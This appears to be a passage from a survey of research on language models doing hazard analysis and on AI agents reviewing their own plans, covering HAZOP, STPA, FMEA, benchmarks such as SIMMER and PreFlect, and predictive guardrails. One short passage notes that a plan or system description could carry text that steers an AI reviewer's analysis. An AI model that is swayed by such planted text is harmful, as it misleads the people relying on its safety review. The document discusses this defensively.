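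A chemical company can spread this effort over many plants, because a pump behaves much the same everywhere. The company in the database example would need a model of its own servers, programs and scripts, and might use it for only one afternoon's work.

Language models appear to remove this obstacle. They could draft preconditions and effects, or a signed graph, within minutes if given the plan, the configuration files and some documentation. A reviewer could also check the draft more easily than a general opinion about the plan, by examining one arrow or one effect at a time.

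Someone still has to do that checking, and some mistakes are much easier to notice than others. If the language model adds a false arrow, the analysis will probably report an odd hazard, which the reviewer can trace back to the arrow. A missing arrow is harder to notice because the analysis just reports fewer hazards. An invented safeguard is also hard to notice because it makes the plan look safer.

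Suppose a language model draws 100 arrows in a graph with 40 nodes, which has 1,560 possible arrows (40 × 39). If each arrow takes one minute to check, a reviewer can check those 100 in less than two hours, but would need more than 24 hours to confirm that none of the other 1,460 belongs in the graph. Reviewers can dismiss many of these in groups, but they need to know the system to do so safely. Language models therefore save much more time on writing a model than on finding what is missing from it.

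### Language models and ontologies

Software can do some of this checking automatically with an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a field and how they can be related. For example, an ontology for hazard analysis might require every deviation to have a cause, so software could reject a draft containing a deviation without one. *Automation of the Hazard and Operability Method Using Ontology-based Scenario Causation Models* (Single, 2022) describes HAZOP software that uses an ontology and no language model, and reports results comparable to conventional worksheets.

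Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, review attempts to combine AI with ontologies. They argue that AI tools can handle large amounts of information but often can't show how they reached a result, while an ontology has a structure that software can process and people can verify. Using each for its strengths is sensible, but an ontology can only check the form of a claim, so "The backup is on another machine" could satisfy every rule and still be false.

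Several systems in the review use language technology to extract information for an analysis. Payette and colleagues (2025) built FMEA knowledge into a model that identifies relevant terms in maintenance records. Younus and colleagues report high precision and recall on 50,000 annotated records from a utility, but these figures measure how well the model labels text, not how many of the utility's hazards an analysis based on those labels would find.

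Researchers can also build the engineering model themselves and then use a language model for the next stage. In their 2026 study of a coding agent, Carlucci and colleagues drew the control structure from public documents, then used a language model to generate candidate loss scenarios. SIMMER uses a symbolic model to grade plans written by AI systems. In both cases, the people responsible for the formal model can check it before relying on any results.

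For the database plan, the choice of input may matter more than the choice of formal method. A graph search can reveal the missing invoices only if the graph has an arrow from the old database to the billing job. A language model can draw that arrow only if its input includes evidence of the job, such as the old server's connection log, which the reviewer can then use to confirm the arrow.

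## Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can also write the whole analysis without anyone building a formal model first. Researchers usually test this by giving a language model a description of a system and asking for a worksheet. Experts then rate the entries or compare them with other experts' analysis.

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, including 29 on FMEA and 10 on STPA. There is less evidence than these totals suggest, because 26 of the papers discuss ideas without fully implementing them, and many of the others rely on small or public examples.

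### HAZOP worksheets

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared HAZOP worksheets written by four models with a worksheet that experts had prepared. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini each worked from a standard prompt and the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments.

All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34 per worksheet, of which about 7 to 13 would be valid at those rates.

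Both results can be true because a sentence can be worded almost like a correct one and still be wrong. For the reactor in the HAZOP example, an expert might write, "The meter reads too low, so the controller opens the valve further." A model that writes "too high" instead changes only one word, but the scenario no longer makes sense, because a controller that detects too much flow closes the valve.

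*Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experience with systems engineering documents, which set out what a system must do. Text-comparison software couldn't distinguish the best AI-generated documents from an expert's, but the researchers found serious faults in those AI-generated documents when they read them.

Lee and colleagues also found that the models mostly suggested procedural safeguards. One such safeguard against too much flow into the reactor could be telling operators to watch the flow meter, which wouldn't help if the meter was wrong.

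Better prompts help somewhat. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) combined several prompting techniques, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, to analyse a portable water production system. Experts on the system then reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The researchers conclude that current tools can help with some parts of a safety assessment, but that caution is still needed with others.

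The Chemical Engineer's *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes a week of work on an application called HAZOP.AI. The results improved greatly as the developers refined the instructions, but some errors always remained. The application sometimes listed failures that weren't credible or drew conclusions that its information didn't support. Unsupported conclusions would be the greater danger in a review of the database plan, because the application could conclude without evidence that the backup is on a separate disk.

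### STPA from a water heater to the analyst's own software

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) used ChatGPT, then running GPT-3, to analyse three versions of a water heater. They asked it 78 questions, such as whether turning on the heater too early could make the water dangerously hot. The researchers, who both had experience with STPA, rated every word of the answers.

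Of the 78 answers, 50 (64%) contained something correct and useful, and 46 (59%) contained something incorrect. The answers got worse as the researchers added valves and a heat exchanger. For the simplest heater, 49% of the words were correct and useful and 11% were incorrect, compared with 28% and 36% for the most complex one. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that the tank's inlet valve had no effect on the temperature of the water flowing out, although cold water coming in would lower that temperature.

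Newer versions of ChatGPT also needed a lot of correction. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions GPT-4 identified. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a car's emergency braking. They found its results unreliable without human intervention, according to Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*.

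In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini work alone on STPA and on FRAM, a method for examining how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause harm. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive, but neither model used systems thinking or followed up on its earlier answers. This is a serious weakness in STPA because each step builds on the one before. For example, a model could list "another program can't read its data" as a hazard and then ignore it when considering the wipe command.

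Raeisdanaei and colleagues got much better ratings. They gave GPT-4o the losses, the hazards and a picture of the control structure for an aircraft's wheel brakes, all from the *STPA Handbook*. GPT-4o then wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 78% of the unsafe control actions and 98% of the loss scenarios correct and useful.

The 98% figure is hard to take at face value because the prompt included hazards from other systems in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios concerned those hazards. In one, a communication error stopped a satellite from collecting scientific data. The annotators rated all 22 correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue that a loss scenario need not involve a particular unsafe control action, which is true, but a scenario about a satellite is still irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. They also acknowledge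 that the handbook may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that leaves less to the model. The model first lists the losses, hazards, controllers and commands. For each command, the software then creates a slot for each type of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill the slot or explain why that type doesn't apply. For the database plan, the model would have to consider what happens if the executor never wipes the old server. But the software would create no slots for a controller that the model left off its list.

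Tetteh and colleagues ran this software with five models on a car's emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. They had no expert analysis for comparison, so GPT-4o may have missed most of the hazards, or Claude Sonnet 4 may have split the same hazards into more entries.

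They also applied STPA to AI tools that do hazard analysis. Such a tool could switch to a different model without recording the change, or a user could send out a report before fixing its errors. Someone could also tamper with the system description to steer the analysis. A company that uses a language model to review plans would face this last problem too, because a plan could contain text that influences the model's review.

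### FMEA and risk ratings

*Chat-of-Thought* (Constantinides, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides an FMEA of industrial equipment, such as pumps and boilers, among several AI agents. A facilitator chooses a question, and the system sends it to the agent with the most suitable role, such as reliability engineer. Other agents check and summarize the answers, and a filter removes useless and duplicate questions after each round.

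Constantinides and colleagues report that experts confirmed the system's reliability, but they give no figures and don't compare the system with a single model. Giving the agents different roles may add little if they share the same knowledge, just as five sessions of one model may all miss the billing job in a premortem.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues also cite earlier studies of FMEA in radiotherapy, in which professionals often disagreed widely about the same failure mode. An expert reference for the scores in that field would therefore be uncertain.

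The largest test of risk ratings comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. The cases differ in details such as the road, the weather, the speeds and who is nearby. Certified safety engineers had analysed each case, and two more engineers had reviewed it.

Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, described what could happen in 1,000 of these cases. They then rated how severe the harm would be, how often a car is in that situation, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. A table in the car safety standard ISO 26262 converts these three ratings into a risk level. The lowest level is QM, which requires only ordinary quality management, and the highest in these cases was C.

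The models usually identified correctly who was at risk. They did much worse at explaining how the situation would become dangerous, and the best score for matching the experts' chain of events was 0.20 out of 1. This doesn't fit well with Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the models generally describe hazardous events well. Another language model assigned these scores, but they correlated closely with certified engineers' ratings on a sample of 180 answers.

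GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for risk level, at 0.261, and chose the right level in about 42% of cases. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into a score for each level and averages the four scores, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. A model that gave every case the same level would score at most 0.25, because it would score zero on the other three.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning often made the ratings worse. Across all nine models, the share of A, B and C cases wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Yet the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, rose from 24% to 53%, perhaps because QM was so common that choosing it more often made more ratings correct. A company that selected a prompt for its overall accuracy could therefore choose one that makes the model rate more of the dangerous cases QM.

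Each case also specified the malfunction, so the test can't show whether the models would have identified it themselves. Identifying possible malfunctions is the harder part of reviewing a new plan.

### Premortems

There is little evidence on how well language models do premortems. In *Adaptive Planning*, Veinott and Lehman (2024) compared students' evaluations of a plan with GPT-4's. They describe this qualitative case study as a first step. Such a comparison can show whether people and models give different kinds of reasons, but not whose reasons would improve the plan more.

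Klein wrote an essay for *Psychology Today* in April 2025, "Can AI do pre-mortems for us?" According to a second-hand account in You On AI Field Guide's *The Pre-Mortem Technique*, he sees value in combining a model's list of risks with a team's work, but he doesn't want the list to replace the meeting. He thinks a team benefits from building the analysis together in a way it wouldn't from reading a finished one.

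Klein's story about the military planning software supports this view, since a model couldn't have known about the developers' shortcut. The objection matters less when a single reviewer checks an agent's plan, because there is no meeting to replace. Team members could write their own lists before seeing the model's. The clerk would still bring up the invoices, and the model's list might lead the others to ask what else reads the old database.

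### Recurring faults and possible remedies

Studies of different methods report many of the same faults. In an analysis of the database plan, they might look like this:

| Fault | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Generic hazard | "Data loss may occur during migration" | Require a step, a cause and a consequence |
| Invented detail | "The nightly cloud backup would limit the damage" | Require a source for every fact about the system |
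| Unsupported score | A detection score of 2 for the row count, with no reason | Require evidence and leave the score to a person |
| Different answers in different runs | One run mentions the backup's location and the next doesn't | Run the analysis several times and combine the results |
| Premature detail | "Store the backup on a 4-terabyte disk", before anyone has checked the database's size | Agree on what the safeguard must do before choosing equipment |

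Gangopadhyay and colleagues found that generic and duplicate entries are common when researchers rely on prompts alone. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, argues that simply asking a model to list hazards doesn't suit safety work, because the answers vary in structure and reviewers can't easily trace them to the input. Its own tool uses standard output formats and has an engineer check the work at fixed points.

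Tetteh and colleagues provide some of the few figures on how much structure helps. They wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations and overconfident conclusions. With no special instructions, the models' answers averaged 1.03 out of 2 for safety. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest raised the average only to 1.05. With 21 specific rules for hazard analysis, it rose to 1.85, and the share of fully safe results rose from 10% to 80%. The researchers wrote both the rules and the marking scheme, so independent experts might find a smaller improvement.

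Invented details are a particular concern in human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) warns that a model may assume a nuclear plant's procedure contains a step that the model has never seen. He proposes requiring the model to cite an approved source for each fact about the plant, or to mark the claim as unsupported and ask for the missing document.

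He illustrates this with operators diagnosing a burst tube in a steam generator, but he doesn't test whether it reduces errors. He suggests a useful test in which researchers withhold a necessary document and the correct answer is to report that it's missing. For the database plan, they could leave out the backup's location and check whether the model asks for it.

Retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, can supply some of the missing facts. It was the main technique in 15 of the 90 papers that Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed. Hildebrandt points out that a model can still misuse the right document, for example by treating general guidance as proof of what a particular plant does. In the car study, every model received three retrieved, solved cases with each new one, and this wasn't enough to make the risk ratings reliable. The study didn't test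 models without those examples, so it can't show how much they helped.

Topcu and colleagues identified unsupported numbers, requirements set too early and unnecessary detail as the main faults in AI-generated engineering documents. Software built by Tetteh and colleagues could make these faults worse in trying to prevent vague answers, because it flags words such as "adequate" and requires every safety constraint to include something measurable. A model that doesn't know how long the company should keep the old server could meet this requirement by writing "30 days", even though nobody has established when the billing job runs. The software also requires evidence for each constraint, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the evidence supports the number.

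Stricter rules can also make the length of an analysis more consistent. When Tetteh and colleagues repeated one analysis three times with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the number of unsafe control actions varied by 18% with no rules and by 2.4% with the full set (standard deviation divided by the average). However, the analyses became less consistent in which safety principles they covered, with an agreement score of 0.54 under the full rules and 0.75 under none. Three runs are too few to be sure of that difference, but the 0.54 score shows that analyses of similar length can still cover different principles.

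Combining analyses from several models sometimes adds very little coverage. Tetteh and colleagues searched for signs of 21 safety principles in their software's analysis of itself. Claude Opus 4.8 covered 17, Claude Sonnet 4 covered 16, and together they covered 18. In another test, four models together covered 17, no more than the best of them alone.

Software that compares two models also has to recognize when different words mean the same thing. At first, the comparison showed complete disagreement because the models used different names for the same controllers. Comparing entries by meaning instead of by shared words raised the match rate by 43 to 61 percentage points.

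### Assistant or independent analyst

Most of these researchers recommend using a language model as an assistant. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) compares models' hazard analyses and safety goals with those of experienced engineers, and concludes that the models could support human experts but not replace them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes automating parts of STPA while people oversee the critical steps, which the researchers hope will make hazard analysis quicker and less dependent on highly experienced experts.

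Those two aims can conflict with good oversight. A developer with no safety training can produce an STPA quickly with a model's help but may not notice that a constraint depends on a backup that the model invented. In the plant study, at least 63% of each model's scenarios were invalid, so a reviewer would have to reject most of them.

An expert reviewer may also search less widely after reading a model's answer. Siddique calls this narrowing the "competence shadow" and describes four causes. The model's categories influence what the engineer looks for, and checking its entries leaves less time to look for other hazards. The engineer may doubt a hazard that the model didn't mention, and managers may shorten the schedule because the first draft took only minutes.

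The order of work therefore matters. Suppose a system has 20 hazards. An engineer working alone finds 12 of them, and a model finds 10. If their findings are independent, the two lists together cover 16. If the engineer reads the model's list first and spends most of the time checking it, they might find only 3 of the 10 hazards the model missed, for a total of 13.

Siddique recommends choosing how people and AI work together with this effect in mind. In one arrangement, the engineer and the model analyse the system separately and someone merges the results. In another, the engineer finishes a first analysis, then asks the model to find gaps in it.

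His argument is mainly theoretical. He estimates that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the model's output, but he didn't measure this in hazard analysis. His measure of quality counts only the hazards found and leaves out the time wasted on false alarms. He cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The consultants weren't safety engineers, but the result shows that people don't always do better with AI assistance than alone.

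The main argument for an independent AI analyst is its low cost. Llama wrote a HAZOP worksheet for about one cent, so a company could afford an analysis of every plan its agents propose, including plans that no expert would have time to read. Even a weak analysis might be better than none. But if the company approved every plan in which the model found no serious hazard, it would also approve plans with serious hazards the model had missed. It would be safer to use the model to refer plans to a person or request more information than to let it approve them.

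Newer models may do better than these results suggest. Most of the studies used GPT-4o or older models, and even the models in the car study were no longer the most capable by late 2026. But the car study's poor risk ratings are a reason for caution, because it used GPT-5.5, which was far newer than the models in the HAZOP study. A more capable model could also reason better about a plant or server and still have no more information about it.

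Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard too, since a correct finding that the experts missed counts as a mistake. Raeisdanaei and colleagues found an example when they asked GPT-4o to link hazards to losses in the *STPA Handbook*'s radiation therapy case. GPT-4o proposed eight links, but the handbook contained only four of them, for a precision of 50%.

One of the extra links connected unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient with physical injury to a patient or non-patient. That link is plainly correct, but the handbook had left it out. If experts had investigated each extra link before scoring, they would have given GPT-4o credit for this one. Similarly, if a model's review of the database plan raises the possibility that another program still reads the old database, and nobody on the team has heard of one, the team should check the connection log before counting the warning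 as a false alarm.

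## AI planners that look for failures in their own plans

An agent can also look for failures in its own plan before it acts. Researchers can test this more directly than they can test a worksheet, because they can run the plan and see whether it works. The agents in these experiments get very different amounts of guidance. Some only have to think of a second option, while others work from a list of known errors or predict the effects of every step.

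### A spare action in case the first one fails

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Devil's Advocate*, tested a simple version of this approach with a GPT-4 agent that carried out tasks on websites, such as finding the colour of a picture frame that a customer had bought. Before each action, they prompted the agent to suppose that its choice was wrong and to name another. The agent stored these alternatives, and if the first action didn't serve its purpose, it returned to the earlier page and tried the next alternative.

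This agent completed 23.5% of WebArena's 812 tasks on simulated websites. An agent that searched a tree of possible actions completed 22.7%. A third agent, which used the first agent's prompts for planning and acting but stored no alternatives, completed 19.8%. Storing alternatives and going back to try them seems to have added about 30 completed tasks. But the first agent completed only six or seven more tasks than the tree search agent, which could also try other actions. Much of the gain may come from having several options, whether or not the agent first supposes that its choice is wrong.

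The agent is prompted for another action, not for a reason the first might fail. That is enough when the agent can go back. For example, opening the wrong order on a shopping site does no harm. Prompting for an alternative wouldn't help with step 5 of the database plan, because no other action can restore the old server's data after the wipe.

### A catalogue of past errors

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, have a reviewer examine the whole plan before the agent starts. The reviewer works from a catalogue of planning errors, which they built in four stages:

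1. An agent using GPT-4.1 attempted 100 questions three times each. The questions required it to combine several facts.
2. The researchers kept the 32 questions that the agent had answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others.
3. Gemini 3 Pro compared the attempts at each question and identified planning errors that explained the difference, which gave 68 diagnoses.
4. The same model merged these into four types of error. The researchers then removed one type, which concerned the wording of searches more than planning.

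Comparing failed and successful attempts at the same question is a good way to find errors that matter, because the question's difficulty can't explain why one attempt failed. One question asked which character an actor from *Sleepy Hollow* played in the final six Harry Potter films. A failed attempt chose Richard Griffiths, who appeared in *Sleepy Hollow* but only some of those six films. The successful attempts found Michael Gambon, who appeared in all six.

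That mistake belongs to the first type in the catalogue, accepting an answer without checking it against every condition. The other two types are persisting with a tool that doesn't work and relying on summaries without reading the source. The catalogue illustrates each type with attempts that made the error and attempts that avoided it.

When the agent writes a plan, a separate session of the same model reviews it, using the catalogue, a list of tools and a summary of the agent's actions so far. The reviewer can report at most two errors, and only errors of types listed in the catalogue. If it finds any, it rewrites the plan using the examples. The agent can also request a new plan when it gets stuck, and the reviewer checks that plan too.

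Wang, Cao and colleagues tested this on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each version of the agent used GPT-4.1 and had one attempt per task:

| Version | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 76 | 46.06% |
| Review and re-planning, without the catalogue | 83 | 50.30% |
| Review with the catalogue, without re-planning | 85 | 51.52% |
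| Review with the catalogue and re-planning | 96 | 58.18% |

Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes and corrects its own output, reached 49.70%, close to the result without the catalogue. A general instruction to look for errors therefore seems to help only a little. With the catalogue, the agent completed another 13 tasks. Some of that difference could be chance, since each task was attempted only once, but the full version also improved an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.30% to 59.39%.

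With both the catalogue and re-planning, the agent solved 38 of the 53 easiest tasks. Without re-planning, it solved 29, one fewer than the ordinary agent. Wang, Cao and colleagues suggest that a reviewed plan can become too rigid to recover from a small error during execution.

The full version cost $54.48 to run on all 165 tasks, 17.64% more than the ordinary agent, which cost $46.31. The extra cost was about 41 cents for each additional task solved.

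Part of the improvement may come from information about the tools rather than better foresight. According to one example in the catalogue, the tool for visiting web pages fails on Wikipedia, but another tool can read the same page. The agent had both tools in the GAIA test. A company whose agents use the same tools every day could also benefit from such notes, but the notes wouldn't help an agent with different tools.

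The catalogue might help with step 3 of the database plan, because trusting a row count resembles trusting a summary without reading the source. But the catalogue comes from research questions, where the worst outcome is a wrong answer. It has no entry for destroying data or for other programs that depend on a server, and the reviewer has to ignore errors it doesn't list.

### How many of the warnings were right

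Wang, Cao and colleagues report that the reviewer flagged critical errors in 74.44% of the plans it examined. They call this a "defect rate", but they don't say how many of those plans would have failed without revision, so the figure only measures how often the reviewer objected.

If the agent had written only one plan per task, the reviewer would have flagged about 123 of the 165 plans. The ordinary agent failed only 89 tasks, so at least 34 of those warnings would have been about tasks it could solve anyway. The real number could be higher or lower, because the agent often writes several plans for one task.

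False alarms do little harm in this system if the revised plan works as well as the original. They would be a bigger problem in a company that sent every flagged plan to a person, because that person would have to read three plans out of four. Researchers could measure the false alarms by running each flagged plan twice, once as written and once as revised.

The reviewer's most common objections were insufficient checking of conditions, at 65%, and poor choice of tools, at 33%. Wang, Cao and colleagues take this as evidence of a basic gap in how agents plan. But the reviewer could choose from only three types of error, so the percentages can't measure how common those errors are among all planning errors.

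### Latent failures in a simulated kitchen

GAIA checks only the final answer, so an agent could do damage along the way and still get full marks. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark designed to detect such damage. Models write complete plans for 100 cooking tasks, and software runs each plan in a symbolic kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects.

Each action has preconditions and effects, as in the plan validator described earlier, but the software also tracks less obvious changes. If the agent cuts raw chicken on a board, the board becomes contaminated, and so does any food that later touches it.

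This lets the benchmark separate two kinds of failure. An immediate failure breaks a precondition, as when the agent tries to grab an egg while its hands are full. A latent failure breaks no precondition but causes harm later. If the agent cuts salad vegetables on the unwashed board, every action succeeds but the salad is unsafe. Some latent failures are irreversible. The agent can add forgotten salt to a soup, but it can't remove the bacteria from the salad.

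In the database plan, saving the backup on the old server is a latent failure of the same kind. It causes no error in step 1 but becomes irreversible in step 5.

Lu and colleagues compared ordinary planning with two ways of looking for failures. In the checklist review, the model writes a draft, checks it against a list of common problems and corrects it once. In step-by-step foresight, the model works out the effects of each action and checks for hazards before adding it to the plan. These are the results for three of the six models:

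| Model | Method | Error-free plans | Plans with latent failures | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Ordinary | 13% | 56% | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | Checklist | 35% | 14% | 1.22 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Foresight | 54% | 17% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ordinary | 11% | 29% | 2.64 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Checklist | 44% | 16% | 1.90 | 0.26 |
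| Claude Opus 4.6 | Foresight | 52% | 20% | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Ordinary | 17% | 32% | 1.97 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Checklist | 27% | 29% | 2.27 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Foresight | 24% | 24% | 1.08 | 0.37 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the most plans without errors when they used foresight, but mainly because it prevented immediate failures. The checklist did about as well against latent failures, leaving them in slightly fewer plans than foresight did. This is encouraging for a reviewer who receives a finished plan and can't influence how the planner wrote it. Immediate failures are also less worrying, since the executor gets an error message and can stop.

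The checklist didn't help every model. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.74 latent failures per plan after the review, up from 0.50, although slightly fewer of its plans had any. The share of its plans with an irreversible failure rose from 20% to 24%. Lu and colleagues suggest that some models can't criticize their own work reliably, so the extra task makes their plans worse. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 27B wrote almost no error-free plans with any method.

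### What each part of the foresight prompt does

Lu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the foresight prompt separately with GPT-5.4. Tracking the state of the kitchen reduced immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures almost unchanged (1.11 to 1.13). Safety checks halved latent failures to 0.55 but reduced immediate failures only to 1.57.

This makes sense, because a model can accurately track what has touched the cutting board without checking whether that is dangerous. Similarly, a planner for the database move could correctly record that the backup is on the old server's disk, then wipe that disk in step 5 without checking whether this would destroy the backup.

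Feedback during execution has a similar limitation. Lu and colleagues tested two methods, ReAct and Inner Monologue, in which GPT-5.4 received an update on the kitchen after every action. Immediate failures almost disappeared, falling to 0.06 and 0.28 per plan, but latent failures rose to 1.98 and 1.91, compared with 1.11 for plans written without feedback. The agent receives no error message when bacteria spread, and the extra actions it takes to correct other mistakes create more opportunities for contamination.

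The benefit of foresight is harder to judge because two models also did more reasoning when using it. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort for ordinary planning but at high effort for foresight, and Claude Opus 4.6 had extra thinking turned on for foresight. Their latent failures per plan fell by 69% and 72%, respectively. The other four models kept the same settings, and their failures fell by 16% to 26%. Some of the larger improvement could come from the extra reasoning rather than the prompt's structure, although the other four models may also follow long prompts less well.

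Lu and colleagues report that foresight significantly reduced GPT-5.4's failures, by an average of 1.48 per plan in their statistical test. They don't explain why their main results imply a reduction of 2.05.

### Prompts that name the hazards

At the end of each plan, the software checks for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances left on. Most of these problems also appear in the checklist and the foresight prompt. The checklist covers whether the agent washed its hands after touching raw protein, washed the vegetables and turned off the stove. The foresight prompt mentions sharing a cutting board between raw protein and vegetables, and serving uncooked eggs. The ordinary prompt mentions none of these problems.

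The experiment therefore shows that models can apply a list of hazards to a plan, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can identify hazards themselves. The state-tracking result comes closest to testing this, and it showed no drop in latent failures.

Another comparison suggests that telling the model about the hazards matters more than the form of the review. When GPT-5.4 was given examples of latent failures before planning and did no review, 32% of its plans were error-free, compared with 35% after the checklist review. But the plans made with examples had more latent failures, 0.64 per plan compared with 0.40 after the review.

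An equivalent prompt for the database plan would include three questions: whether customers can write to the database during the copy, whether the backup is on the disk that the agent will wipe, and whether another program reads the old database. An agent would probably answer those questions well, but whoever wrote them would already know what was wrong with the plan.

A company could still write a useful list without knowing the answers in advance, because database moves, like kitchens, have much the same hazards each time. Anyone who has moved a few databases would include the first two questions, and a careful administrator would include the third. With that list, the agent would know to look for other programs, but it would still need the connection log to find the billing job. The approach is weaker for new kinds of plans, because nobody has the experience to write the list.

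PreFlect is a fairer test in this respect, since its catalogue came from different questions than those in the final test. But both sets of questions involve finding facts on the web with the same tools. Researchers could test broader generalization by removing one hazard from the kitchen checklist, such as appliances left on, and counting how often the model still turns off the stove.

### Checking each action on screens and in homes

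Agents that operate computers or phones often check one action at a time, because the screen can change after they have made a plan. *WorldGUI* (2025) describes a desktop agent that reviews its plan once, then checks before each part whether that part is still necessary.

A separate model can also act as a critic. In *OS-Oracle* (2025), a critic judges each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and the agent gets up to three chances to propose a better one. GPT-4o sometimes hallucinated or judged actions incorrectly in this role, so the researchers trained a smaller model for it. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a catalogue of typical errors, such as skipping a required earlier step, to create training examples for a critic. Training a critic this way avoids putting the catalogue in every prompt, but makes it harder to add new kinds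 of error.

Other systems predict what an action will do. In *PrecogUI*, Kang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a phone agent that predicts the layout of the next screen before it taps. They tested it on long tasks interrupted by pop-ups, blank screens and other disturbances. An agent that only reacted to the current screen succeeded 41.5% of the time. Adding a memory of past problems and successes raised this to 52.1%, the predictions raised it to 61.8%, and a controller that could also undo mistakes raised it to 68.4%.

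The predictions helped much less on tasks without disturbances, where they added 2.3 percentage points instead of 9.7. The agent has rules for detecting pop-ups and blank screens, which are among the disturbances that Kang and colleagues put into the test. Like the kitchen prompts, these rules specified in advance what kinds of trouble to expect.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) aims to predict harm that appears much later. In one example, an agent changes a computer's main version of the Python programming language to make a project run. The project works, but other services that need the old version break, as the billing job would. In SafePred, a language model predicts the short-term and long-term effects of each action and compares them with written safety policies. If every option is too risky, the agent has to reconsider.

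Chen and colleagues report that the system behaved safely in more than 97.6% of cases on their benchmarks. They acknowledge that the policies limit what it can predict.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether such predictions are what makes agents safer. They tested four models on office-style digital work and simulated household tasks. The agents worked without predictions, with predictions as optional advice, or with a system that blocked any action it predicted to be unsafe.

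Optional advice raised the safety scores of two models on the digital tasks and lowered those of the other two. Agents usually changed their action after reading a prediction, but the new action was seldom safer. On the household tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra never requested a prediction.

Blocking worked better on the digital tasks, where it improved all four safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100, though three of the models completed less of their work as a result. On the household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini 3.7 Flash but fell for the other three models. Blocking used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) on the digital tasks and three times as many on the household ones. PreFlect's review of whole plans used far fewer tokens.

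Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the predictions, and some of the safety gains remained. An agent may therefore benefit from having to stop and reconsider, even when the warning is wrong. The studies of catalogues and checklists didn't include a comparable test. Such a test could give a reviewer a catalogue of irrelevant errors, or use a kitchen checklist about something other than food safety, to show how much of the improvement depends on what the list contains.

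## Analysing a system once or each plan before it runs

Lu and colleagues wrote their kitchen checklist before any model had planned a meal, and each model then applied it to one plan at a time. A company can divide its hazard analysis similarly. In design-time analysis, people examine the agent, its tools and the company's servers once, before anyone relies on them, and update the analysis when any of these change. In per-plan analysis, a reviewer examines one proposed plan before it runs.

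People who analyse a system at design time may have weeks, and they can consider every kind of plan the agent might write. But they don't know the circumstances of any particular plan. They can foresee that the agent will one day wipe a server, but not which server or what will depend on it by then. Someone reviewing the plan just before it runs could find out, but may have only a few minutes.

### How industry does both

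A chemical plant has a HAZOP or a similar study before it opens, and its operators then use other checks for individual jobs. A permit to work authorizes named people to do one job in one place during a set period, such as welding on a tank on Tuesday morning. Before signing it, a supervisor confirms that someone has drained the tank, locked its valves and tested the air for gas. In a job hazard analysis, the workers divide the job into steps and list the hazards and precautions for each.

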